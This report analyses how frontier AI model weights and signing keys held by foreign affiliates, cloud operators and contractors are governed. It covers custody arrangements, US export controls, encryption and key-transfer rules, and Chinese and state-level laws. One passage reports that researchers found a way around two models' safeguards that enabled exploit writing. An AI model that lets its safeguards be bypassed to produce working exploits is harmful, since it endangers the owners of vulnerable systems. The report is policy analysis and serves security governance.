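# Governing model weights and signing keys held by foreign affiliates and contractors

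## What are model weights and signing keys, and how do they come to be held abroad?

OpenAI, Google and the other companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) run copies of their models in data centres in other countries, and some of the secret keys that authorise their software pass through systems that other firms operate. The firm holding a copy abroad may be a subsidiary, a cloud operator, a local partner or a vendor. It has duties to the developer through ownership or contract, but it must also obey the state in which it operates. The governance problem is to work out what the developer's own government can require of such a firm, what the foreign government can demand from it, and how useful either power is once somebody has a copy of the file.

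In this report, the home state is the state where the developer, as ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, which for most frontier developers is the United States. The host state is the state where the foreign firm is domiciled or where the weights or keys are physically located (these can be two different states). An affiliate is a separate legal entity under common ownership or control with the developer, such as a subsidiary or joint venture. A contractor is an outside firm bound to the developer only by contract, such as a cloud operator or an evaluator who tests models before release.

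### Weights, decryption keys and signing keys

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's outputs. Almost all of the money spent building the model goes toward producing these weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove the developer's safeguards.

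The file is valuable but not especially large. Its size is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in a little over thirteen minutes. Running the model is harder than copying it, because the chips must hold all the weights in memory at once. A one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting working memory. A company or government agency could easily obtain this rack of equipment.

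Developers can encrypt the weights file, which makes it useless to anyone without the secret decryption key. But the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, so the key, or something that can use it, must be available wherever the model runs.

A signing key makes digital signatures, which machines use to check that software, a model, a login token or a command comes from an authorised source. The developer generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a certificate. To sign a file, the developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of it and processes that fingerprint with the secret key. The user's machine calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the two match. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was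 the developer.

OpenAI had to deal with that gap in 2026. Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* (2026) reports that on 31 March attackers hijacked the account of the lead developer of Axios, a widely used software library. OpenAI signed its Mac applications through GitHub Actions, an automated build service, and the signing process downloaded and ran a malicious version of the library. TechRadar's *OpenAI flags third-party data issue* quotes OpenAI as saying that this process had access to the signing material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other applications, and adds that malware signed with such a certificate would almost certainly get past a computer's protections. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse and replaced the material as a precaution. The old certificates were due to stop working in May, a month or more after the compromise.

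OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, on another exposure of a signing certificate, explains why a developer might delay revocation. Revoking a certificate also affects the genuine applications signed with it, and Macs may then refuse new downloads and first launches of them. OpenAI therefore gave users until 12 June 2026 to update before revocation. In the meantime, it relied on Apple's notarisation, a separate approval that Macs check for by default. OpenAI had arranged for Apple's system to refuse new approvals under the old certificate, so a fake application would run only if the user overrode the warning. The company also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

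A developer can revoke a stolen signing key, which largely ends the harm. Until then, the thief can pass off false software or releases as the developer's own to everyone who trusts the signature. Revocation also protects a computer only after it receives the notice, which may take some time if the computer is offline. Copied weights cannot be revoked. They work without any contact with the developer, and no order or lawsuit can establish that every copy has been deleted. Almost the only limit on the loss is that the weights become less valuable as better models appear. A decryption key is an intermediate case, because destroying it disables every copy that is still encrypted but has no effect on copies that someone has already decrypted.

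### Ownership, custody and use

When people ask who "has" a model, they tend to conflate legal title, the right to use the model, and custody. Legal title is ownership of the intellectual property. The right to use the model usually comes from a licence or a service contract. Custody is the practical power to read, copy, use or destroy weights or keys, whoever legally owns them.

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed on 22 April 2026, show that a single contract can separate ownership of a model from the right to use it and from custody of it. Google keeps all intellectual property rights in its models, including a version that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). But only the customer may use that fine-tuned version, and Google promises not to access it even after the contract ends. The machine that stores it may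 be in the customer's building but run by Google's staff, so custody depends on who can log in and who has physical access.

A government should establish custody first, because a court can confirm that Google owns a model without retrieving a copy of it. Companies also publish least about custody. The arrangements below differ mainly in who has it.

### Five ways of holding weights abroad

The oldest arrangement is the research subsidiary, and Google DeepMind in London is the best-known example. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists it as an active private company incorporated in September 2010. Its ultimate parent is Alphabet, the American company that also owns Google. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 suggest that the London company does not, to any great extent, own the models, employ the researchers or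 run the computers. It earned £1,325 million that year by selling research and development to the rest of the group. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and charge it for the cost. Its tangible assets were furniture and fixtures with a book value of £176,000, and its only intangible asset was £1.2 million of goodwill. DeepMind had transferred intellectual property to another group company on 31 October 2019, as part of a wider reorganisation.

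The absence of intellectual property from DeepMind's accounts is weak evidence that the London company owns no weights, because it treats research costs as expenses in the year they arise, and any weights it owned would not appear as an asset. The absence of computer equipment with any book value is better evidence of where the weights are held. Without such equipment, the company is not running a frontier model on its own machines, so the weights its researchers work with presumably sit on servers belonging to another part of Google. The people able to copy them would be researchers with sufficient access rights and the administrators of those servers. Their legal employers are other Alphabet companies, which the directors do not name. The accounts also do not show which country the servers are in or how many people in London, if any, could take out a complete copy.

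When a developer sells a model through another company's cloud, custody moves outside the developer's corporate group. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives customers access to models from many developers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that each AWS Region (a cluster of data centres in one part of the world) where Bedrock operates has one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer. After the developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock makes a full copy of the developer's software in that account. A model sold in a dozen Regions is therefore held in a dozen such accounts. The Bedrock service team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer cannot enter them. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because the developer never sees their prompts and answers, but it also leaves the developer without custody of its own model there. AWS refers to "inference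 and training software" rather than weights, but Poolside, whose models run on Bedrock, describes its models as encrypted at rest within a deployment account.

AWS publishes a list of the companies that provide the infrastructure for each Region, updated on 28 July 2026. A100 ROW GmbH provides it in Frankfurt, Amazon Data Services UK Limited in London and Amazon Data Services Emirates LLC in the UAE. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has its own German company. The list is meant to tell customers who processes their data, and it does not identify which legal entity holds the developers' models. A German court could easily find A100 ROW GmbH, but an outsider cannot tell from either document whether anyone at that company could reach a model in a deployment account, or whether only the Bedrock team working from another country could.

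Some governments want a local company to run the cloud. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the German public sector planned to launch in 2026. Its operator is Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP (SAP, 2025). Delos runs on Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand its German infrastructure to 4,000 graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) for this kind of work. At least three companies could therefore have access to the weights. If OpenAI's models run on machines in Delos's data centres, Delos employees have physical access to those machines. Microsoft might have a technical route through software updates or support. However, OpenAI might have supplied the weights in a form that neither company can read. OpenAI did not name a custodian for the weights or mention encryption keys, so it is unclear who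 can reach them. SAP also mentioned expanding later through co-location providers, which rent out space in data centres, and each provider would be another company with physical access to the building.

The furthest a developer can go in this direction is to put its model on the customer's own premises. Google Distributed Cloud is Google hardware and software that an organisation installs in its own data centre, and its air-gapped version has no connection to the public internet. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* lists three Singaporean government bodies among the first users: the Government Technology Agency, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Home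 Team Science and Technology Agency.

Google Cloud has published more about custody here than the other companies. It offers its large generative models only in installations that Google operates. Customers use them through an interface, get no licence to the models and may not download any part of them. The general security terms still cover the possibility that someone on the customer's side could copy a Google model. The customer must limit access to a reasonable number of people with a legitimate need, control who can copy or back up the files, keep the hardware in secured rooms and track the custody of storage media. It must also report any breach promptly and delete the models when the contract ends. Because the machine is offline, Google cannot check compliance over a network. It has to rely on its own operators on site, the verification clauses in the main contract, or trust.

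Google and the agency therefore share custody, with Google's operators controlling the software and the agency controlling the room. The public terms do not identify the Google company that employs the operators at a given site, which matters because a local Google subsidiary and an American one answer to different courts in the first instance. The terms also do not make clear whether the agency's own technicians, who have physical access to the hardware, could extract usable weights. For the network-connected version of the product, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes hardware that protects weights while the model is running. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, likewise claims that model owners can guard against unauthorised access or tampering, though both companies are describing products they sell.

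Contractors can gain access by any of these routes, and the same Google terms document one of them. Google lets a customer authorise its "employees, agents, and subcontractors" to use the software, and the people given access to Google's models to deploy or maintain the service may also be agents. An engineer from an outside maintenance firm could thus be one of the few people able to copy a model file. The engineer's employer would have a contract with the customer but perhaps none with Google. Google's security terms set no condition on the agent's nationality or the country where the agent's employer is incorporated, and they do not require anyone to publish the names. The public has no way of knowing how many such firms there are or which states they come from.

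An outside evaluator who tests a model by sending it prompts through the developer's interface can use the model but does not have custody of its weights. If the developer hands over the weights so that the evaluator can inspect or retrain the model, the evaluator has both use and custody, and the weights become subject to the laws of the evaluator's country.

| Arrangement | Probable custodian | States with a claim to govern |
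|---|---|---|
| Research subsidiary (Google DeepMind, London) | Other Alphabet companies that employ the staff and run the servers | United States; United Kingdom; wherever the servers are |
| Foreign cloud region (Amazon Bedrock, for example in Frankfurt) | The Bedrock service team, on infrastructure from a local AWS company | The developer's home state; United States, as home of AWS; Germany and the EU |
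| Cloud run by a local partner (OpenAI for Germany) | Delos Cloud, if the weights are on its machines; possibly Microsoft | United States; Germany and the EU |
| Appliance on the customer's premises (Gemini in Singapore) | Google's operators together with the agency that controls the room | United States; Singapore |
| Contractor or evaluator with access | The contractor's own employees | The developer's home state; the contractor's state; wherever the equipment is |

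### Why developers accept this

The simplest reason to hold model weights abroad is speed. A model that answers questions in real time responds faster when it runs near the user, which also lowers network costs. Training depends far less on location, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper for a project that Google's charitable arm funds. Latency can therefore explain why a developer puts finished models in Frankfurt or Singapore to serve local users, but not why it would train new ones abroad.

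The usual explanations for building large clusters abroad are power and money. A frontier data centre can need gigawatts of electricity, and in some parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centres, and some states are considering them. Other governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. But Brookings also observes that the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, which weakens the claim that developers must build elsewhere. Capital may be the stronger draw, at least in the Gulf, where the sovereign funds of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have been able to invest in AI infrastructure.

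OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* shows several of these motives. The company announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026, as part of a partnership that includes the Emirati company G42, Oracle and NVIDIA. In return, the UAE would invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI also said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, an area that holds up to half of the world's population, which is again an argument about latency. Agreements between the U.S. and UAE governments support the project, but the cluster's size alone does not determine which models OpenAI will run there.

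Residency demands lead to weights being held abroad more indirectly. The Singaporean agencies and the German public sector want their data to stay in the country, under local control. They don't particularly need the weights to be there, but if the data can't leave, the model has to run in the country, which requires sending a copy of the weights there.

The London laboratory exists to attract and keep skilled researchers. DeepMind reported staff and related costs of just over £1 billion for 2024, and its directors list the loss of skilled people among the company's main risks. Researchers who do not want to move to California need access to the models where they live. That access does not require keeping a copy of the models in Britain, but it may let people there make one.

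Developers take on physical risk along with these advantages. A Brookings paper reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The paper also predicts that host governments will gain leverage as the investment grows, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive.

Most of these reasons apply to weights much more than to signing keys. A signature is tiny, so a developer can make it at headquarters and send it anywhere with the software. If an outside firm can reach a signing key, the cause is more likely to be convenience in building and releasing software than latency or electricity. OpenAI's Mac certificates were exposed this way.

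## Can export controls govern weights that are already abroad?

Export control is the part of US law that best fits weights held abroad, because it applies to the item itself as well as to the company that owns it. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Their coverage of weights has changed over time. From January 2025 the EAR contained a rule written for weights, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter. On 19 November 2026 BIS deleted the rule on weights and tightened the rules on chips.

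### How US law follows an item

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current on 7 April 2026, items "subject to the EAR" include everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items with a close enough connection to US technology. If weights count as an "item", a copy of a model trained in Texas stays subject to the EAR after it reaches Frankfurt.

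The copy may still not have needed a licence to get there. BIS gives sensitive items a classification number on the Commerce Control List, and other provisions set out which classifications need a licence for which countries, recipients and uses. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and usually need no licence. The regulations don't cover published software and information, so they no longer apply to weights that a developer posts for anyone to download.

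Licence requirements apply to events. If a developer in California sends a controlled model to its London subsidiary, that is an export. If the London company sends it on to Singapore, that is a reexport, and the London company needs US authorisation just as its parent did. If the Singapore recipient passes the model to another firm in Singapore or starts using it for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

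An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. Releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The equivalent abroad is a deemed reexport. These rules don't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and it is not obvious whether weights should be treated as object code or as technology. They resemble object code because only a machine can read them, but they are also the result of costly research, which is closer to the EAR's definition of technology. If weights are technology, a developer has to consider the nationality of every employee who can open the file, whereas if they are more like object code, it only has to consider where the file goes.

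The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to items that have never been in the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. BIS developed the rule for physical goods, and its best-known use is for chips that foreign factories make with American tools.

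Foreign-made software that incorporates controlled US software is also subject to the EAR when the US part exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations under the tightest restrictions. This could in principle cover a model that a foreign company has fine-tuned from American weights, though it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the percentage.

### The classification of January 2025

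The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first direct control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe it as a global licensing framework that sorted countries into three tiers for advanced chips and certain model weights.

The weights had their own classification, 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Few if any finished models had reached that level at the time. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the threshold. The controlled group would therefore shrink whenever somebody published a stronger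 open model. The exemption for closed models makes sense because restricting one achieves little when anybody can download an equally powerful open model.

The licence requirement for weights classified under 4E091 applied worldwide, so a developer needed a licence or an exception to send them even to Britain or Canada. BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l). Foreign-made weights came under the EAR if they were produced by a "plant" (here, a data centre), or a major component of one, that consisted of listed advanced chips or computers subject to US jurisdiction. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on NVIDIA chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to Germany, unless an exception applied. A note to that section extended the rule to foreign-produced weights that someone had trained further or compressed.

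An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) removed much of this burden from the developers most likely to own such models. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described it, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled closed weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo. Because eligibility depended on where the parent company was headquartered, an American firm's subsidiary in London or Singapore could also benefit. BIS also wanted the most advanced US weights to be stored abroad only under stringent security conditions. For American developers' affiliates, the rule would therefore have worked mainly as a security standard.

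Companies from less favoured countries faced the same test even inside the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces BIS guidance to cloud providers about customers whose ultimate parent was based outside the listed countries. Under that guidance, a provider helping such a customer train a 4E091 model should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation, because weights are digital and easy to send abroad later.

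None of this took practical effect. The rule entered into force on 13 January 2025 with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not amend the regulation, however, and section 734.9(l) was still in the official text eleven months later. Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

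### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. Such a letter is a notice to one named company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even foreign nationals it employed in the United States. Press reports traced the letter to a US company that had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The concern was that users could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

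Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons on short notice, and it disabled the models for all users worldwide, so the export control in effect shut them down domestically too. A control on weights alone would not have had this effect, since a developer knows where it has sent copies of a file much better than it knows each customer's nationality.

On 26 June Lutnick issued a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not from the one for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved deployment to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It is unclear whether Commerce then withdrew the original letter, narrowed it or granted a licence, so some of the letter's requirements may still apply.

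The exemption for employees allowed an Anthropic engineer from India to work on Mythos 5 again, but nothing in Mayer Brown's account suggests that it covered a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity. The exemption also did not cover foreign contractors unless they were on the list of trusted partners.

Commerce relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce did not rely on classification 4E091, although it was still in the regulations. Using it would have meant reviving a rule the administration had promised to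 abolish, and 4E091 covered only weights, whereas the letter also covered access to the models.

Mayer Brown accepts that the reported cyber capabilities provide a factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk, but it has legal doubts. The EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Commerce also used the military-intelligence provision, which concerns particular countries, to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

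The sharpest dispute is over remote access. A customer who sends prompts to a model on a server in Virginia receives answers but never the weights. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website, remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it. The government could argue that a model capable of writing a working exploit delivers sensitive technology in its answers. Mayer Brown offers a similar reading, in which BIS meant to control the models' offensive outputs rather than AI models in general.

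These doubts are much weaker for the weights themselves. If a developer sends a complete model file to a company in another country, the file has left the United States, and the old advice on cloud software does not help the developer. Whether weights are technology, software or neither is still open to argument, but Commerce would not need its new theory of remote access to win.

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, could have settled some of this. The company sued to overturn the directive and block its enforcement (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225), arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. That is one of the few arguments open to a challenger, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. The return of Fable 5 may have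 given the government grounds to argue that the case was moot. Its current status is unclear.

### What still reached weights after 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. Such a rule binds at once, while the agency collects comments and may revise it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and that comments are due by 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the repeal removed classification 4E091, exception AIA and the foreign direct product rule for weights.

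The Commerce Control List therefore no longer has a specific entry for model weights. US-origin weights are still subject to the EAR wherever they are, if they count as software or technology and are unpublished. They are now most likely classified as EAR99, so a developer can ordinarily send them to its subsidiary in London or Singapore without a licence. It still needs one for embargoed destinations, for most dealings with companies on the Entity List (BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations), and for prohibited uses such as military intelligence in China. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

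Most weights made abroad are no longer subject to the EAR. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in section 734.9(h), but that rule covers chips, computers and related technology, not models trained on them. The French company in the earlier example could now send its weights to Germany without US permission, although its NVIDIA chips would remain under US control. The same may be true of an American developer whose subsidiary trained a model from scratch in Abu Dhabi. The weights would arguably be foreign-made, and the United States would have to show that they contained enough controlled US software or technology to make them subject to the EAR.

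The new controls apply to computing power. Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is made up of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An NVIDIA H100 chip rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including a foreign operator that had no part in importing it, and there is no exception for US-headquartered operators.

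Controls on chips can affect weights indirectly. Holland & Knight note that BIS intends to cover a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but provides AI models to a Chinese company. If an American developer runs its model in Malaysia and sells enough access to a company based in Shenzhen, the developer may need no licence for the weights, but the data centre may need one for the chips that run them. Section 744.24 would not apply if a Malaysian technician copied the weights onto a drive.

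The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The National Law Review (2026) lists what these reports must contain. (The UAE, covered by a separate July 2026 rule, has an exception for preapproved entities.) The headquarters test therefore still applies to chips but no longer to weights. This gives American developers a reason to run models through their own foreign subsidiaries, which can get chips more easily than locally owned contractors can.

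BIS's authority for parts of the rule is in doubt. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, which was not yet law when the firm wrote on 18 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government. BIS's authority is probably strongest where it licenses a shipment of chips based on their intended use. It is weaker where the chips are already in place and only the customer changes.

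### Encrypted copies and the keys that open them

Export law treats an encrypted file differently from a readable one. Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard (FIPS 140-2 or its successors) or is equally effective.
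- Nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country.

End-to-end encryption here means the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, or between their security boundaries within each country, and no third party gets the means of decryption. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so a developer may keep an encrypted backup of its weights in a Singapore data centre for its own use. The data centre's ability to access the encrypted file is not an export or a release either.

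Section 734.19(a) covers the transfer of "access information", a term the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) added to the regulations. It means information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as decryption keys and passwords. A developer that would need authorisation to transfer the weights needs comparable authorisation to transfer the key if it knows that the transfer would lead to an unauthorised release. For this purpose, a release of software includes object code, which avoids some of the uncertainty about how to classify weights.

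Suppose a US developer sends encrypted weights to its Singapore subsidiary, meeting all four conditions, and sends the decryption key months later. Sending the encrypted weights is not an export. When it sends the key, the developer has to check whether it would be allowed to send the readable weights to that subsidiary on that day, and the answer has changed over time.

| When the key is sent | Does the developer need a licence? |
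|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026, for a closed model above 10^26 operations | On paper, yes, unless exception AIA applied; BIS did not enforce the requirement |
| From 12 June 2026, for Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Yes under the original letter, unless Commerce has since lifted the requirement or granted a licence |
| From 19 November 2026, for other US models | Ordinarily no, for a subsidiary and a use that no other restriction covers |

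A developer can place an encrypted copy of its weights abroad while the law is permissive, then find that the law has tightened by the time it wants to use the copy. The law sometimes loosens instead, and since 19 November most developers have been able to send both the encrypted weights and the decryption key.

Small changes to the example alter the result. If the parent gives the key to the cloud company that runs the servers, a third party has the means of decryption, and the encryption no longer qualifies as end-to-end. If someone deliberately keeps a backup in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China, the storage condition is not met. If a Chinese citizen on the subsidiary's staff opens the weights, there may be a deemed reexport to China, assuming weights are technology. Even then, an EAR99 item would often need no licence, but a model under a letter like Anthropic's might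 need one.

The exemption makes sense if the key is well protected. But the law regulates handing over the key, and a subsidiary can also obtain it by theft or by ordering an employee to extract it. On paper, section 734.15(b) covers both cases, because anyone who uses access information to release controlled technology or software, even to themselves, needs the same authorisation as an exporter.

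A signing key is not normally access information, because it makes signatures and does not decrypt anything. It could become access information if a server releases the decryption key to anyone who presents a token signed with the signing key, which then works much like a password for the weights. A developer that knew this would need the same authorisation for the signing key as for the weights.

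Another provision covers software licence keys, which let a customer use a program or renew the right to use it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024) gives them the same classification as the software they unlock. BIS adopted this wording in December 2024 as part of the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The provision covers the keys that customers use, and it probably does not extend to the signing key a vendor may use to produce them.

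An ordinary code-signing key is probably neither software nor technology, so the EAR probably do not cover it, and an encrypted backup of it abroad would not need the exemption in section 734.18. This reading seems to be untested. If it is right, an American developer can give a foreign contractor the power to sign releases in the developer's name without an export licence, even where sending the model would require one.

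### China as the home state

China also claims control over technology that its companies take abroad. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and exporters of restricted technologies need a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Beijing company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the catalogue. That description fit the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules.

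The entry defines the controlled algorithm by its function, whereas 4E091 depended on how much computation went into training. A developer therefore cannot avoid the entry by training a smaller model, but it also sets no threshold for how dangerous or advanced the algorithm must be. Its main effect was to give Beijing a veto over a sale. TikTok was already serving recommendations worldwide, and the listing did not stop it. When a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026, the published arrangement was for the venture to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. ByteDance kept the underlying technology and licensed it. Beijing had influenced the terms through its control over the transfer, without needing to get anything back.

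The Manus case suggests that China may try to control the sale of a company even after it has moved abroad. Manus was founded in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April, Chinese authorities reportedly prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it, acting under foreign-investment security rules rather than the technology catalogue.

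A strict headquarters test would not have covered Manus, because the company was based in Singapore and was about to have an American parent. China relied on where the company and its technology had come from, much as the EAR cover US-origin items wherever they are. China also had leverage over anyone with family, staff or assets there, which a government can use to make a buyer return shares and money. But if Meta's engineers had already studied the code or copied a model, unwinding the purchase would not remove their knowledge or the copy.

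### Copies that do not move

The United States has the same difficulty with weights that have already left. If a copy stays in a Frankfurt data centre with the same holder and the same use, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer. If BIS introduced a new classification for weights, the holder would not break the law by keeping the file. It would need a licence to send the copy to Singapore, give it to another German company or put it to a new use, but probably not to keep running the model as before.

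BIS faced this problem with chips already abroad in November 2026. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the hardware stays in the same rack. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift. In practice, the threat to operators is that BIS will cut off their supply of new chips.

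That threat is less effective for weights. A data centre needs spare parts and newer hardware, so losing its supplier disrupts its operations. A contractor with a readable copy of a model can keep running it for years. Losing updates and access to the developer's next model would matter a good deal to a commercial partner, but very little to a contractor that has decided to steal the model.

Licence keys give the home state somewhat more control. Under section 734.19(b), if BIS starts requiring a licence for a piece of software after a customer has it, the requirement also applies to later keys for that software. A developer that issues 30-day keys could therefore lose the right to renew them, and the deployed model would stop working within a month. This works only while the model has to run in the developer's software. Someone who extracts the decrypted weights can load them into another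 program that does not need a key.

Penalties can deter people who have something to lose in the United States. Wilful violations of the 2018 Act carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and BIS can bar a company from receiving US exports. An American parent company or a cloud operator that depends on NVIDIA chips has strong reason to take these penalties seriously, but a foreign intelligence service has much less. BIS may investigate abroad, but under its own regulations its officials must follow the host state's laws as far as possible, so they cannot just enter a Singapore data centre and search it. They also have to learn about the transfer, which is difficult when the developer still has its original file.

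## What other duties can a home state place on the parent company?

A home state can also regulate the parent company and hold it responsible for what its foreign units do with the weights, because the parent has offices, money and directors within reach of the home state's courts. Unlike export controls, a duty to keep weights secure applies all the time, so a developer could breach it just by leaving a copy poorly guarded in Frankfurt. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted duties of this kind, although the American laws barely mention affiliates and contractors.

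### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on any "large frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the repealed export classification. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

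That last phrase is broad enough to include a researcher at a London subsidiary and a technician at a Singapore cloud company. The framework must also apply to the developer's frontier models, with no limit on where the copies are, so on an ordinary reading the developer's duty extends to a copy in Singapore. But only the developer has the duty. SB 53 uses "affiliate" only to calculate revenue, so a subsidiary that merely stores weights has no obligation of its own, and neither does a contractor.

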